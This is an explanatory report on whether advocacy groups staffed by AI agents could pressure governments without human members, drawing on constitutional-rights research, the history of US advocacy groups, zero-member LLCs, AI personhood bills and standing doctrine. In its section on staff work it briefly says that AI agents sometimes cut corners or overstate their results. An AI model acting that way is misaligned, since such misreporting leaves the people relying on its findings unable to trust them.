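# Whether AI-staffed advocacy organizations could exert leverage without human members

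## What an AI-staffed advocacy organization is, and why organized groups protect rights

An advocacy organization tries to change what a government or company does, usually on behalf of a cause or a class of people. In an AI-staffed advocacy organization, AI agents do most of the research, drafting, monitoring and outreach, and make most of the day-to-day decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, email or code. An organization can still be AI-staffed if people founded it, fund it or sit on its board.

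Suppose a state's law gives every applicant for disability benefits a right to written reasons when the benefits agency turns them down. Each night a group of AI agents downloads the agency's published decisions, picks out refusals issued without reasons, drafts a complaint to the ombudsman about each one, and posts a running count on a website. The count is accurate and costs little to produce. The agency's director reads it and has to decide whether to change anything. Nobody will picket the office, no bloc of voters will raise the matter with the governor, and no caseworker will stop work over it. Does the director have a reason to comply? More generally, can an organization with AI staff and no human members create consequences for violating a right?

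In this report, leverage is the ability to make a government or company better off complying with a right than violating it, by penalizing violations or credibly threatening to. An organization can be correct and widely read without having leverage. A member is a person who belongs to an organization and whom it can call on to vote, pay, strike, turn out or help govern it. Someone who only donates or subscribes to a mailing list is a supporter. Staff, whether people or AI agents, do the daily work. A memberless organization has staff and usually a board, but no members who elect its leaders or act when it calls on them. AI staffing is separate from the lack of members. Groups with human staff and no members existed long before AI, and a large trade union could hand its research department to AI agents without losing any members.

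### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who does the daily work | Who decides | Whom it can call on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools inside a member organization | Human staff and officers, with AI help | Leaders whom the members elect | Its members |
| AI staff under a human board | AI agents | A board that sets aims, checks the work and can stop it | Supporters, if it has any |
| AI staff with nominal humans | AI agents | AI agents in practice, while people lend their names and signatures | Supporters, if it has any |
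| No humans at all | AI agents | AI agents | Nobody |

A union that uses an AI agent to draft grievances keeps all its leverage and gets through its paperwork faster. A human board gives an AI-staffed organization people whom a judge, reporter or official can question, but nobody it can mobilize. Organizations whose humans are only nominal are harder to classify. A founder who signs the registration and then approves whatever the agents send without reading it looks like a working board on paper, and outsiders may be unable to tell them apart.

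The agents in the benefits case could work under an attentive board, a nominal one or none. The choice greatly affects who controls the organization and who answers for its mistakes, but it matters less to the director, who faces no members under any of these arrangements.

### Why written rights need organized defenders

In their 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg ask why governments respect some written rights and ignore others. Their summary of the argument, *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, argues that a written right cannot by itself stop a government from violating it, because the government has a near-monopoly on force. James Madison called such clauses "parchment barriers". Governments comply when violating a right would hurt them politically, and citizens can make that happen by protesting, voting, suing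 or disobeying together.

The first of two obstacles is what Chilton and Versteeg call a coordination problem: citizens have to agree that the government crossed a line. *Empirical Constitutional Studies* (Dyevre 2023), a review of their book, quotes its example of hate speech, which some citizens think free speech covers and others do not. A precise constitutional clause can settle the matter, but most clauses are vague and rights conflict with one another, so the text seldom settles it alone. Linos (2021), in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, finds the word "coordination" awkward because people in a dispute over rights care very much who wins, whereas drivers in the standard coordination game do not much care which side of the road everyone uses as long as it is the same one. Her point implies that announcing a rule is not enough at this stage, and that an organization has to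 persuade people with opposed interests that one side is in the right.

The other obstacle is a collective action problem. Even citizens who agree that the government broke the rules may stay home, because protesting carries legal or physical risk and one more protester changes little. Each would go if they were sure that many others were going, but nobody can be sure of that in a large population of strangers.

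Organizations ease both difficulties. They can persuade their members and others that a violation took place, and they can assure a would-be protester that others will join. Chilton and Versteeg call rights that come with such organizations "organizational rights". Nobody can exercise the right to unionize without a union, or the right to form parties without a party, and most people practise religion in a congregation. These bodies exist for other purposes, but government restrictions on them threaten their operation, so they have both a motive and the means to resist. The constitution also protects them directly, as unions, parties or churches, which gives them a stronger legal claim than a human rights group has when it objects to the treatment of other people.

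Free speech and freedom from torture have no such built-in defenders. Groups like the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) exist, but they depend on people who care about protecting rights for its own sake. Linos, expanding on the book's explanation, says this base is weaker because unions, churches and parties give their members regular contact and concrete benefits that outsiders do not get, whereas an advocacy group gives its donors a thank-you note, some address labels and an occasional invitation.

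The book's discussion of schools, hospitals and media outlets is even more relevant to AI-staffed organizations. These institutions have professional staff, money, legal existence and an obvious interest in the rights to education, health or free speech. Chilton and Versteeg nonetheless count those rights as individual ones because, in Dyevre's account, such institutions lack a loyal and motivated membership and the state can easily win them over. If that is correct, competent staff and a stake in the outcome give an organization little leverage without committed human members.

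Chilton and Versteeg think the mechanism can work without democracy or independent courts. Many autocrats hold elections and rely on constitutions that favour them, so they want to be seen following the rules, and a well-organized group can use that to its advantage. Sometimes the group does not even have to act. Linos cites the book's example of the Russian Orthodox Church, which for years did not have to assert its rights because Vladimir Putin's government found it too powerful to challenge.

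### The evidence across countries

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested six political rights using several statistical methods and a dataset of constitutional rights for 186 countries. They found that organizational rights were associated with better protection in practice and that individual rights were not.

Countries that adopt a right may already differ from those that do not, which can bias such a study. A government friendly to unions, for example, may be more likely to write union rights into the constitution. In the working-paper version, Chilton and Versteeg tried to correct for this by using the rights each country had adopted since 1946 to calculate a yearly "ideal point", a score for its general preference for constitutional rights. They used these scores to estimate how likely each country was to have a particular right in its constitution,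 then compared countries that had the right with countries that were similarly likely to have it but did not. This matching works only if the score captures the differences that matter, and Dyevre notes that Chilton and Versteeg themselves regard the assumptions behind matching as heroic in their later book.

The book covers eight rights in 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. The rights to unionize and to form political parties and the freedom of religion were associated with better practice, but free speech, the prohibition of torture, freedom of movement, and the rights to education and healthcare were not. For each right, Chilton and Versteeg compared countries with and without it, then the same countries before and after adopting it. They also compared each adopting country with a control group that made no such change over an 11-year window, and finally ran regressions with control variables.

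Torture is an example of how the comparisons work. The share of countries whose constitutions prohibited it rose from 41 percent in 1946 to 66 percent in 2016. Countries with a prohibition typically had more torture than countries without one. Countries that adopted a prohibition did not torture less in the following five years, and the trend in the control group was similar. After adding control variables, there was no difference between the two groups of countries.

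Chilton's summary of *How Constitutional Rights Matter* lists other kinds of evidence, including case studies in Russia, Poland, Myanmar, Colombia and Tunisia. Two survey experiments are directly relevant to what an AI-staffed organization might hope to achieve by publishing. Chilton and Versteeg told some Turkish respondents that their government's ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause, and told some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. Dyevre reports that support for the policies barely moved. The experiments suggest that a correct legal finding changes few minds when the audience has no attachment to its source. They do not show that persuasion fails in general, because a line of text in a survey is a weak substitute for a union or a church speaking to its own people over years.

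Chilton and Versteeg compare even the constitutional rights that did best to "speed bumps". Organized groups can use them to slow a government down, but a government determined to repress will usually get its way. Still, Linos observes that a temporary delay sometimes ends a project for good.

### Objections to the causal claim

None of this evidence comes from a randomized experiment, and *Is a Science of Comparative Constitutionalism Possible?* (Khosla 2022) argues that the comparisons cannot support Chilton and Versteeg's causal conclusions. Nobody can observe how much torture a country would have had without its ban. If torture was becoming more socially acceptable when countries banned it, a flat rate could mean that the bans prevented a rise. Conversely, respect for religious freedom may have been growing anyway, and making it a constitutional right may even have slowed that growth.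 A control group helps account for pressures that affect many countries at once, as Dyevre points out, but it cannot reveal the opposing forces within each country.

Khosla's objection is logically sound, but he offers these histories as possibilities and does not show that they occurred. To account for the whole pattern, hidden trends would have to run against individual rights and in favour of organizational ones. The trend in favour of organizational rights could arise simply because strong unions win constitutional recognition and are also strong enough to protect themselves without it. The constitutional text would then do less than Chilton and Versteeg think, but the case for organized pressure would survive because the organizations would do just as much.

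Niels Petersen and Konstantin Chatziathanasiou made a related critique, questioning measurement and causal inference across the field. Chilton and Versteeg (2021), in *Measurement and Causal Identification in Constitutional Law*, replied that researchers had already worked on these problems, that the mix of methods their critics wanted was well under way, and that judging a literature fairly requires a systematic review. Their reply defends the field's practice but does not supply the missing counterfactuals, and Dyevre, who admires the book, still wants replications before anyone treats the results as settled.

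Linos questions whether anyone can divide rights cleanly into individual and organizational ones, and she thinks the emphasis on material benefits leaves too much out. People also join religious movements, human rights campaigns and nationalist groups for belonging and purpose. An organization defending a right that people exercise alone can therefore still attract committed members.

She nonetheless finds support for the theory in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments closed both churches and schools. Religious groups fought back with lawsuits, protests and the help of political allies. Most US states wrote religious exemptions into their distancing rules, and in Israel ultra-Orthodox leaders helped force the government to drop a plan for local lockdowns. Religious groups sometimes lost, as when the US Supreme Court refused relief to churches in California and Nevada. Parents had numbers,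 money and a strong grievance, but no national organization, and they did little to resist school closures. Teachers had unions, and in some places schools put teachers' interests first.

The parents had potential members but no staff, the opposite of the benefits-agency case. Their example shows that large groups achieve little without organization, but not what an organization can achieve without members. The cross-country data don't show this either, because they compare rights, not types of organization. Unions, churches and parties all have members, staff, funds, premises and legal status, so we cannot use the data to attribute the effect to any one of these.

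### What staff do and what members supply

Staff at an advocacy organization detect violations by reading records, filing information requests and comparing an agency's conduct with its rules. They explain the violations to courts, reporters or the public. They also coordinate action by choosing the demand, the date and the target and telling everyone involved, and they prepare lawsuits. As of late 2026, AI agents can do much of the desk work in all these tasks. They can go through large sets of documents, draft complaints and legal arguments, write and run monitoring software, and carry out tasks with many steps. But they sometimes cut corners or overstate their results, which is a serious fault in a group whose findings must hold up when opponents check them.

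Members supply things that an organization's target wants or fears losing. A politician needs their votes and an employer needs their labour. They can block a street or fill a hearing room, and because showing up takes time and sometimes courage, officials may read it as a sign of how much people care. Their dues give the organization an income that no single donor can withdraw. Members also give it legitimacy. When nurses elect a leader, officials have some reason to believe what that leader says nurses want. Money is the easiest of these to get elsewhere, since one rich supporter can replace thousands of dues payers, though the organization then depends on that supporter.

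Staff can do part of the work of coordination, but the rest depends on members. An AI agent can send ten thousand people the time and place of a protest, but the message solves the collective action problem only if each of them believes that the others will come. Members of a union or a congregation can believe this because they know each other and have turned out together before. An organization without members has no such history, so it has to seek leverage through outside people and institutions, such as a judge who can issue an order, an editor whose readers vote, or a legislator who controls an agency's budget.

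## Staff-run advocacy groups before AI

Advocacy groups with paid staff, donors and no active members have worked in the United States for decades, and they are the closest precedent for an AI-staffed organization. Most are small. *Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner 2011) found that memberless groups in a directory of national public affairs associations had a median of six staff and a budget of about $319,000, compared with four staff and $100,000 for groups made up of individual members. Their record gives some idea of how far research, drafting and lobbying can influence a government without members to call on.

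### From local chapters to national offices

Harvard political scientist and sociologist Theda Skocpol gives the best-known account of how professional groups became so prominent. In 1955 more than two dozen American associations each enrolled between 1 and 12 percent of the country's adults. They included veterans' associations, fraternal lodges, women's clubs and the main union federation. Most had local chapters that met regularly, elected officers and collected dues. In her 2004 essay *Voice and Inequality*, Skocpol estimates that 3 to 5 percent of adults held a leadership role in the 20 largest associations in 1955. At least half of those 20 also took part in legislative campaigns or public crusades.

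Over the following decades most of these federations shrank, while the number of national associations of all kinds rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to about 23,000 in 1990. Many of the new groups, such as public interest law firms and think tanks, had no members, and others had only a mailing list.

Skocpol attributes the change partly to money. From the late 1950s the Ford Foundation, and later other foundations, gave grants to public interest groups, so their founders could start without dues. Computerized direct mail then let a single office raise money from strangers across the country. Lawyers and policy analysts also had more officials to approach, because federal courts became more willing to hear class actions, Congress hired thousands of professional staff, and agencies took on new areas of regulation. After a 1969 law required agencies to write environmental impact statements, for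 example, environmental groups hired experts to influence them. Meanwhile the old federations were losing their appeal. Most had excluded Black people or separated men from women, and the Vietnam War put many educated young people off patriotic brotherhoods.

In her view, well-educated people were the first to leave. Skocpol, Cobb and Klofstad (2005), in *Disconnection and Reorganization*, looked for evidence in the official biographies of Massachusetts state senators. Until 1960, at least four-fifths of the senators listed a lodge, a veterans' association or a similar group. After 1965, they increasingly listed advocacy groups and the boards of nonprofit institutions. The sample is narrow, and the biographies record the ties that politicians wanted to advertise, but the change suggests that belonging to a lodge had lost its political value.

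The civil rights lawyer Marian Wright Edelman used the new method to set up the Children's Defense Fund, with foundation grants and a staff of researchers and lobbyists. John Gardner likewise used gifts from wealthy friends and purchased mailing lists to start Common Cause, which campaigned for government reform. Skocpol's essay in The American Prospect quotes two other scholars, who say managers like supporters who join by post because they "contribute without 'meddling'".

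Skocpol credits professional groups with bringing expertise into policy debates and with speaking for people who could not easily organize themselves, such as poor children. She does not want the segregated lodges back, but she thinks people without money or degrees lost leverage. The lodges and unions had taught blue-collar members to run meetings and had pressed for broad social programmes. The new groups drew most of their supporters from the educated upper middle class and had to keep foundations and large donors happy.

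### The GI Bill and the Clinton health plan

Her main example of what a membership federation could do is the GI Bill of 1944, the law that sent American veterans of the Second World War to college. University presidents and New Deal liberals at first favoured a more complicated and much less generous scheme. The American Legion, a veterans' association, drafted its own bill, which offered every returning veteran up to four years of education after high school, along with family and employment benefits, business loans and mortgages. Thousands of local Legion posts and dozens of state organizations then campaigned to win over even conservative members of Congress. The Legion also stood to gain, because it hoped to recruit many of the 16 million Americans who served in the war. The unions and churches that Chilton and Versteeg describe likewise fight hardest for rights that keep their own organizations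 going.

In 1993 and 1994 the Clinton administration tried to extend health insurance to all Americans, another goal with wide public support. Specialized professional and advocacy groups influenced the drafting, which produced a plan too complex for most citizens to follow. Hundreds of business and professional groups then lobbied against it. No federation with chapters across the country mounted a campaign like the Legion's, and the plan failed.

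The two bills differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of membership. Veterans in wartime were an unusually popular cause, and the health plan, unlike the GI Bill, threatened established industries. Skocpol calls the evidence on policy effects spotty and offers some of her claims as hypotheses.

She also cites the sociologist John McCarthy, who later worked on the directory study with Walker. McCarthy compared the two sides of the American abortion dispute at a time when polls showed more support for the pro-choice side. The pro-life side nonetheless had far more effect on legislation than its share of public opinion would suggest. McCarthy argued that this was because it could build on existing institutions and social networks, while its opponents relied on professional organizations and direct mail.

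### Evidence that staff-run groups win

The political scientist Jeffrey Berry is more optimistic about professional advocacy. Berry (2000), in *The New Liberalism*, compared the work of Congress in 1963, 1979 and 1991. According to *Birkenstocks in Gucci Gulch*, Philanthropy Roundtable's review of the book, he counted how often each organization appeared in coverage of each year's bills in two national newspapers and a congressional weekly. He concluded that citizen groups, which lobby for a cause rather than a business or profession, had helped shift Congress's focus from economic equality toward the environment, consumer protection and civil rights. They sometimes won on these issues despite direct business opposition.

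The Feed Grain Act of 1963 is an example of lobbying before citizen groups became active. No consumer or environmental groups came before the Senate Agriculture Committee to question farmers' price supports or ask about pesticides, and the bill passed two weeks after leaving committee. Berry (1993), in *Citizen Groups and the Changing Nature of Interest Group Politics in America*, credits liberal citizen groups with helping to break up many of the closed circles that had made policy this way.

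The review also describes a case in which members seem to have counted for less than staff. The Christian Coalition had a mass membership and spent $5.9 million on political advocacy in the first half of 1996, but it had only three lobbyists in Congress. Americans United for the Separation of Church and State, a small group by comparison, had 22 people in its Washington office. Congress passed four of the ten items in the Coalition's programme, but President Clinton vetoed two and the Supreme Court struck down another, so only one became lasting law. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the single lasting law suggests.

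Baumgartner, Berry and three colleagues later studied a random sample of issues to avoid selecting only memorable fights. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they asked Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently and followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. Citizen groups accounted for about 14 percent of lobbying registrations but 26 percent of the interest groups that played a major part in these issues. Individual businesses accounted for over 40 percent of registrations but only 14 percent of major participants. Major participants often achieved little because most of the issues saw hardly any change, and one of the best predictors of success was defending the existing policy. An organization that wants an agency to start obeying a neglected law can cite the law's text, but it still has to change the agency's established practice.

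Many citizen groups have members, so neither study isolates what staff can do alone. Grossmann (2006), in *Institutionalized Pluralism*, measured staff and membership separately for 1,710 Washington organizations that claimed to speak for some part of the public. He measured their prominence by counting their appearances from 1995 to 2004 in the Washington political press, congressional testimony, presidential papers, agency rules and federal court documents. Organizations with more political staff were more prominent in all five, and each additional staff member was associated with about 23 percent more press mentions. The number of members was significantly associated with prominence only in court documents and, among groups devoted to a particular issue, in the press. Prominent groups can afford to hire more people, so prominence may explain some of the association with staff size. Grossmann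 also treats prominence as a precondition for influence, not as proof of it.

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund is the leading example of a group that succeeded in court without a mass membership. Its lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, although the ruling did not ensure that officials would obey it. Two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, later grew through litigation. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable review, Ford Foundation grants covered as much as 90 percent of their budgets until they won their first cases and could attract other foundations.

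### Whether memberless groups displaced membership groups

If professional groups pushed membership groups aside, growth in professional groups should have held back membership groups. Walker and colleagues tested this using data on 4,832 organizations from the public affairs section of the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, in editions from 1968 to 2003. They classed a group as memberless if its entry mentioned no members and described it with a word such as "institute", "fund" or "foundation". Membership groups made up 59 to 69 percent of the total throughout. Memberless groups had their largest share in 1968, before the boom in professional advocacy that was supposed to have favoured them.

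Walker and colleagues then looked at peace, women's and human rights groups in more detail. They counted the new groups of each type for each year from 1965 to 1997. They regressed those counts on the numbers of existing groups with and without members, controlling for congressional hearings, press coverage, federal grants to states and localities, and personal income. Displacement would mean that more memberless groups led to fewer new membership groups.

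Researchers found that more memberless groups led to more new membership groups in the peace and human rights fields. Among women's groups, memberless groups weakly displaced membership groups, an effect that came entirely from the years before 1978. In all three fields, people founded more memberless groups where there were more membership groups. Existing membership groups predicted these foundings better than existing memberless groups did. The benefit had a limit because the two types competed for the same money and support in a crowded field.

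Walker and colleagues explain the pattern as a division of labour. Only about half of new memberless groups tried to influence government, and many of the others existed to help membership groups. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for instance, helps people create and maintain local community organizations, and the People's Project sent paid canvassers to recruit members and donors for groups such as the Sierra Club.

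These results are weaker evidence against Skocpol than they first seem. The study counts organizations, not people, so a club with 500 members counts as much as the American Legion, and it leaves out the directory's other sections, including the one for labour unions. Mass membership could have collapsed while the mix of advocacy groups stayed the same. Walker and colleagues accept that being a member may now mean less than it once did. The regressions also rest on only 33 yearly observations per field, and a shared cause could explain some of the apparent mutual support. A war scare, for example, might lead people to found both types of peace group.

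### Leverage of their own, or borrowed from movements

This record could mean that memberless groups have leverage of their own, because they know their subject, stay with it for years and can take a government to court where the law gives them the right to sue. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* concludes that expertise gives environmental organizations privileged access when Congress is considering legislation. The record could also mean that these groups do well when a movement around them supplies the pressure. The Legal Defense Fund's history supports both readings. It won by legal argument, but it began as the legal arm of the NAACP, a mass-membership organization whose Topeka branch recruited the parents who sued in *Brown*.

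Lobbying practice favours the second reading, at least in legislatures. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes most lobbying as cooperation with officials who already agree. The group contributes research, publicity and staff time, and the official sets agendas and persuades colleagues. This help is valuable but isn't leverage, because it gives the group no way to penalize an official who disagrees. Leech and colleagues note that large memberships do put pressure on politicians who worry about re-election. A group without members has to find that pressure elsewhere. In the benefits-agency case, the agents' count of unexplained refusals would probably worry the director more in a state with an active disability movement, even if the movement had no connection to the agents.

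The best test of whether advocacy groups need members to have leverage would be a memberless group that kept winning on an issue nobody else had organized around. The Children's Defense Fund comes fairly close, since children cannot vote or strike, and it claims many legislative and budget victories. But it worked with Democrats, other liberal groups and social service agencies, so its record does not show what it could have won alone.

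### Human staff, donors and reputations

All these groups employed people, so they are limited evidence about AI agents. Skocpol describes much of Washington advocacy as professionals contacting fellow professionals, sometimes former classmates. An advocate who misleads a congressional aide may lose access, and a lawyer who misleads a judge may lose the right to practise, which gives aides and judges some reason to trust them. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the penalty for a false claim would have to fall on the organization or the people behind it. Grossmann's findings on staff should also be applied to AI agents with caution. He argues that groups become prominent when officials come to accept them as representatives of some part of the public, and extra hours of desk work may not win that acceptance.

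Donors gave staff-run groups credibility as well as money. Thousands of small donations are at least modest evidence that part of the public cares, and Berry says that the Ford Foundation's prestige made public interest law firms respectable to other funders. An AI-staffed organization could have donors too, but because it would cost little to run, it might never have to persuade a foundation, or anyone else, that its work was worth supporting.

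## Legal existence and the right to sue

A judge can order an agency to obey the law even if almost nobody else cares about the case, so lawsuits are an obvious tool for an organization without members. To sue in its own name, an organization must legally exist and have someone authorized to represent it in court. It also needs standing, a stake in the dispute that the court recognizes. AI agents can prepare most of the paperwork, but in the United States they cannot meet any of these requirements without human help.

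### Companies without owners

Corporations and limited liability companies (LLCs) are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and sue. Software is not a legal person, but the law professor Shawn Bayern thinks it can get most of the same abilities by running a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he argued that American LLC statutes are flexible enough to allow this with no human owner. In company law, an LLC's "members" are its owners, not the people an advocacy group can call on, so a zero-member LLC is a company without owners.

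Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, under which the company does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software depends on.
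4. The founder withdraws, leaving a company with no members and the software in charge.

The company could then open a bank account or hire a lawyer to file a lawsuit.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under a uniform LLC act that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that the act does not list this rule among the provisions founders cannot waive, and concludes that an operating agreement can override it. His main critic, Matt Scherer, replies that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that a definition does not override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's provisions allow for periods without members.

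Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But his example of a company briefly without members is a family LLC whose last owner has died and whose heirs have 30 days to step in. A judge might accept that temporary gap and still refuse to let a company go without owners permanently.

Bayern has a fallback for states that require an LLC to have members. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, whose operating agreements leave decisions to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no person owns either one. Alternatively, an operating agreement could name 1,000 strangers as members and require 990 of them to approve any change, so that in practice they could not interfere. Only one state would have to accept one of these designs, because other states normally leave a company's internal governance to the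 state where it was formed.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki agrees that software can lawfully control LLCs and most other kinds of company, but considers this a serious danger. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over companies with human controllers. Governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if its own becomes stricter. This secrecy would handicap an advocacy group, because officials and reporters would have little reason to trust it if they could not find out who ran it.

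Other countries are less permissive. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, reports that most scholars in Germany think a limited company can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

### The ordinary nonprofit

Advocacy groups rarely need any of these devices. Most US states let founders set up a nonprofit corporation with a board but no members. The directors choose their own successors, so the organization can continue indefinitely without holding a wider election. State laws generally require directors to be natural persons, and the minimum number ranges from one to three depending on the state. The directors can leave nearly all the daily work to AI agents, but they keep a legal duty to oversee it.

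This takes a few people some time, but it gives the group a legal form that courts and banks recognize, a route to tax exemption, and humans who can answer questions. A company without owners would mainly attract a founder who does not trust people to carry on the mission. Bayern and colleagues imagine a founder who wants software to preserve an archive forever, without a board that could change its purpose.

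### Laws on AI personhood and AI managers

Idaho enacted a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee enacted one in April 2026, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy summarizes as clarifying that a "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program or any type of machine. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, of which only these four had passed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court.

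These laws should not affect a nonprofit with human directors, because the legal person is the corporation, not the software that does its work. An Oklahoma bill would make this explicit. According to BillTrack50, it would deny personhood to AI without changing the legal status of any corporation or association. The Oklahoma House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no enactment as of its last entry, on April 21. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reported in September that a legislator there was preparing a similar bill.

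It is less clear how these statutes would apply to a zero-member LLC. The company would still be the legal person, but a judge could decide that its founder was using a contract to give software a status the legislature had denied it.

Two other bills would bar AI systems from management. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. It would also require owners to keep control over AI systems that could affect human welfare, property or public safety. Ohio's HB 469 would bar AI from leadership positions in business entities (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

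Neither bill seems to have become law. LegiPlex's *Missouri House Bill HB1746* (2026) lists no action after a committee referral on March 11, 2026, and the status page for the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* showed it still in a House committee in April. Even if both passed, they would not stop a human director from approving whatever the agents propose, unless courts treated that director as a front.

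Delaware may go the other way. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a company that an AI agent would manage and that could sue and be sued in its own name at the agent's direction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the industry side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, so both are promoting their own plan. They argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway and that a legal form gives victims someone to sue. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and recommend that natural persons stay in control.

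The Delaware company would still involve people. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires an existing Delaware entity to be the company's sole member, name an individual as a point of contact, and be able to shut the agent down. The experiment would last 30 months. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that no legislator had introduced the bill.

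An advocacy group would have much more independence as an ordinary nonprofit than in this form. A committee that includes the secretary of state and the attorney general would decide which companies could take part, and officials could suspend them. A group suing Delaware would therefore need the state's continuing permission to take part. The draft also exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act.

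### Why an organization needs a lawyer

People can represent themselves in US federal courts, but corporations and other artificial entities can appear only through a licensed lawyer. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), in which a council of prisoners asked a court to waive the filing costs of its lawsuit. The justices held that only natural persons can get that waiver, partly because the statute's wording implied that anyone who qualified could also represent themselves.

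An AI-staffed organization can draft a complaint for very little money, but it needs a lawyer to file it, and a volunteer director who isn't a lawyer can't do so. A person with the same grievance and software can file without a lawyer, which helps explain the recent rise in AI-assisted pro se suits.

Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers submitted, and then defended, court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but lawyers must still check their filings, so the number of cases an organization can bring depends on how much lawyer time it can get.

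State rules on the unauthorized practice of law also limit what the agents can do for other people. They generally reserve legal advice and representation for licensed lawyers, with exceptions that vary by state. Publishing general information about benefits law is usually safe, but telling a particular applicant which claim to bring, or drafting the claim, may not be. It is often unclear whether a software tool or the organization operating it has broken the rule. Consumer law applies too. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer.

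England has gone further in allowing AI to do legal work. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, but human solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces.

### Suing for members

Federal courts normally hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, or soon will. Associational standing is an exception that lets an organization sue over injuries to its members without being injured itself. *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977) set three conditions. At least one member must be able to sue individually, the case must relate to the organization's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy can require members to take part individually. A request for a court order usually meets the last condition, while a claim for damages often fails it because each person's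 loss is different.

The plaintiff in *Hunt* was a Washington state agency that promoted the state's apples and had no members in the usual sense. It was challenging a North Carolina labelling rule. The Supreme Court let it sue because Washington's apple growers and dealers had the "indicia of membership", the practical signs of belonging to an organization. They elected the commissioners, they alone could serve on the commission, and they paid for its work.

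Lower courts have used the same approach with advocacy groups that had members in practice but not formally. In *Friends of the Earth v. Chevron Chemical* (1997), an environmental group had never formally defined its membership, but the Fifth Circuit let it sue because its supporters had joined voluntarily, elected its board and provided money. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Department of Transportation* (2020), an airline passengers' group had disclaimed members in its articles of incorporation, but the D.C. Circuit accepted it as a membership organization after looking at the part its supporters actually played.

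The American Legal Foundation, a media watchdog, complained to the Federal Communications Commission about ABC's news coverage and then sued, saying it represented supporters who watched the network. In *American Legal Foundation v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found no sign that these supporters chose the group's leaders, guided its work or financed it. An AI-staffed organization with a mailing list and a wealthy donor would look much more like this group than like Friends of the Earth.

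A real membership can still be very small, since one injured member is enough. A large membership does not make up for the lack of an injured member. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that some of the Sierra Club's more than 700,000 members would visit the forests at issue, and required a named member with a specific injury. Members can also join because of a lawsuit. Morley and Hessick's *Against Associational Standing* cites *Pennell v. City of San Jose* (1988), in which the Court recognized the standing of a landlords' group formed for that case.

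The most useful recent precedent is Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the 2023 case that ended most race-conscious college admissions. Edward Blum, who founded the group that sued, had used websites to find rejected applicants. Harvard argued that the group was not a genuine membership organization because its members had no control over it when it sued. The Supreme Court answered that the group had 47 voluntary members at that time, and that courts need not look further into how an organization operates when it has identified members and represents them in good faith. On that reasoning, AI staff should not disqualify a group whose members have knowingly joined, but an organization without members would need to find some before it could rely on this precedent.

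### Suing over its own injury

A group without members might argue that the government has injured the organization itself by forcing it to spend money. *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) largely rules this out. Medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone, saying the rules had made them pay for studies, petitions and public education. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy. Otherwise, any group could challenge any policy by spending money to oppose it.

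This matters even more for AI-staffed organizations because they could monitor almost anything for very little money. If computing costs counted as an injury, a group of agents could sue over every rule it had read. The benefits-agency group from the opening example cannot rely on the cost of its nightly count of refusals to show injury.

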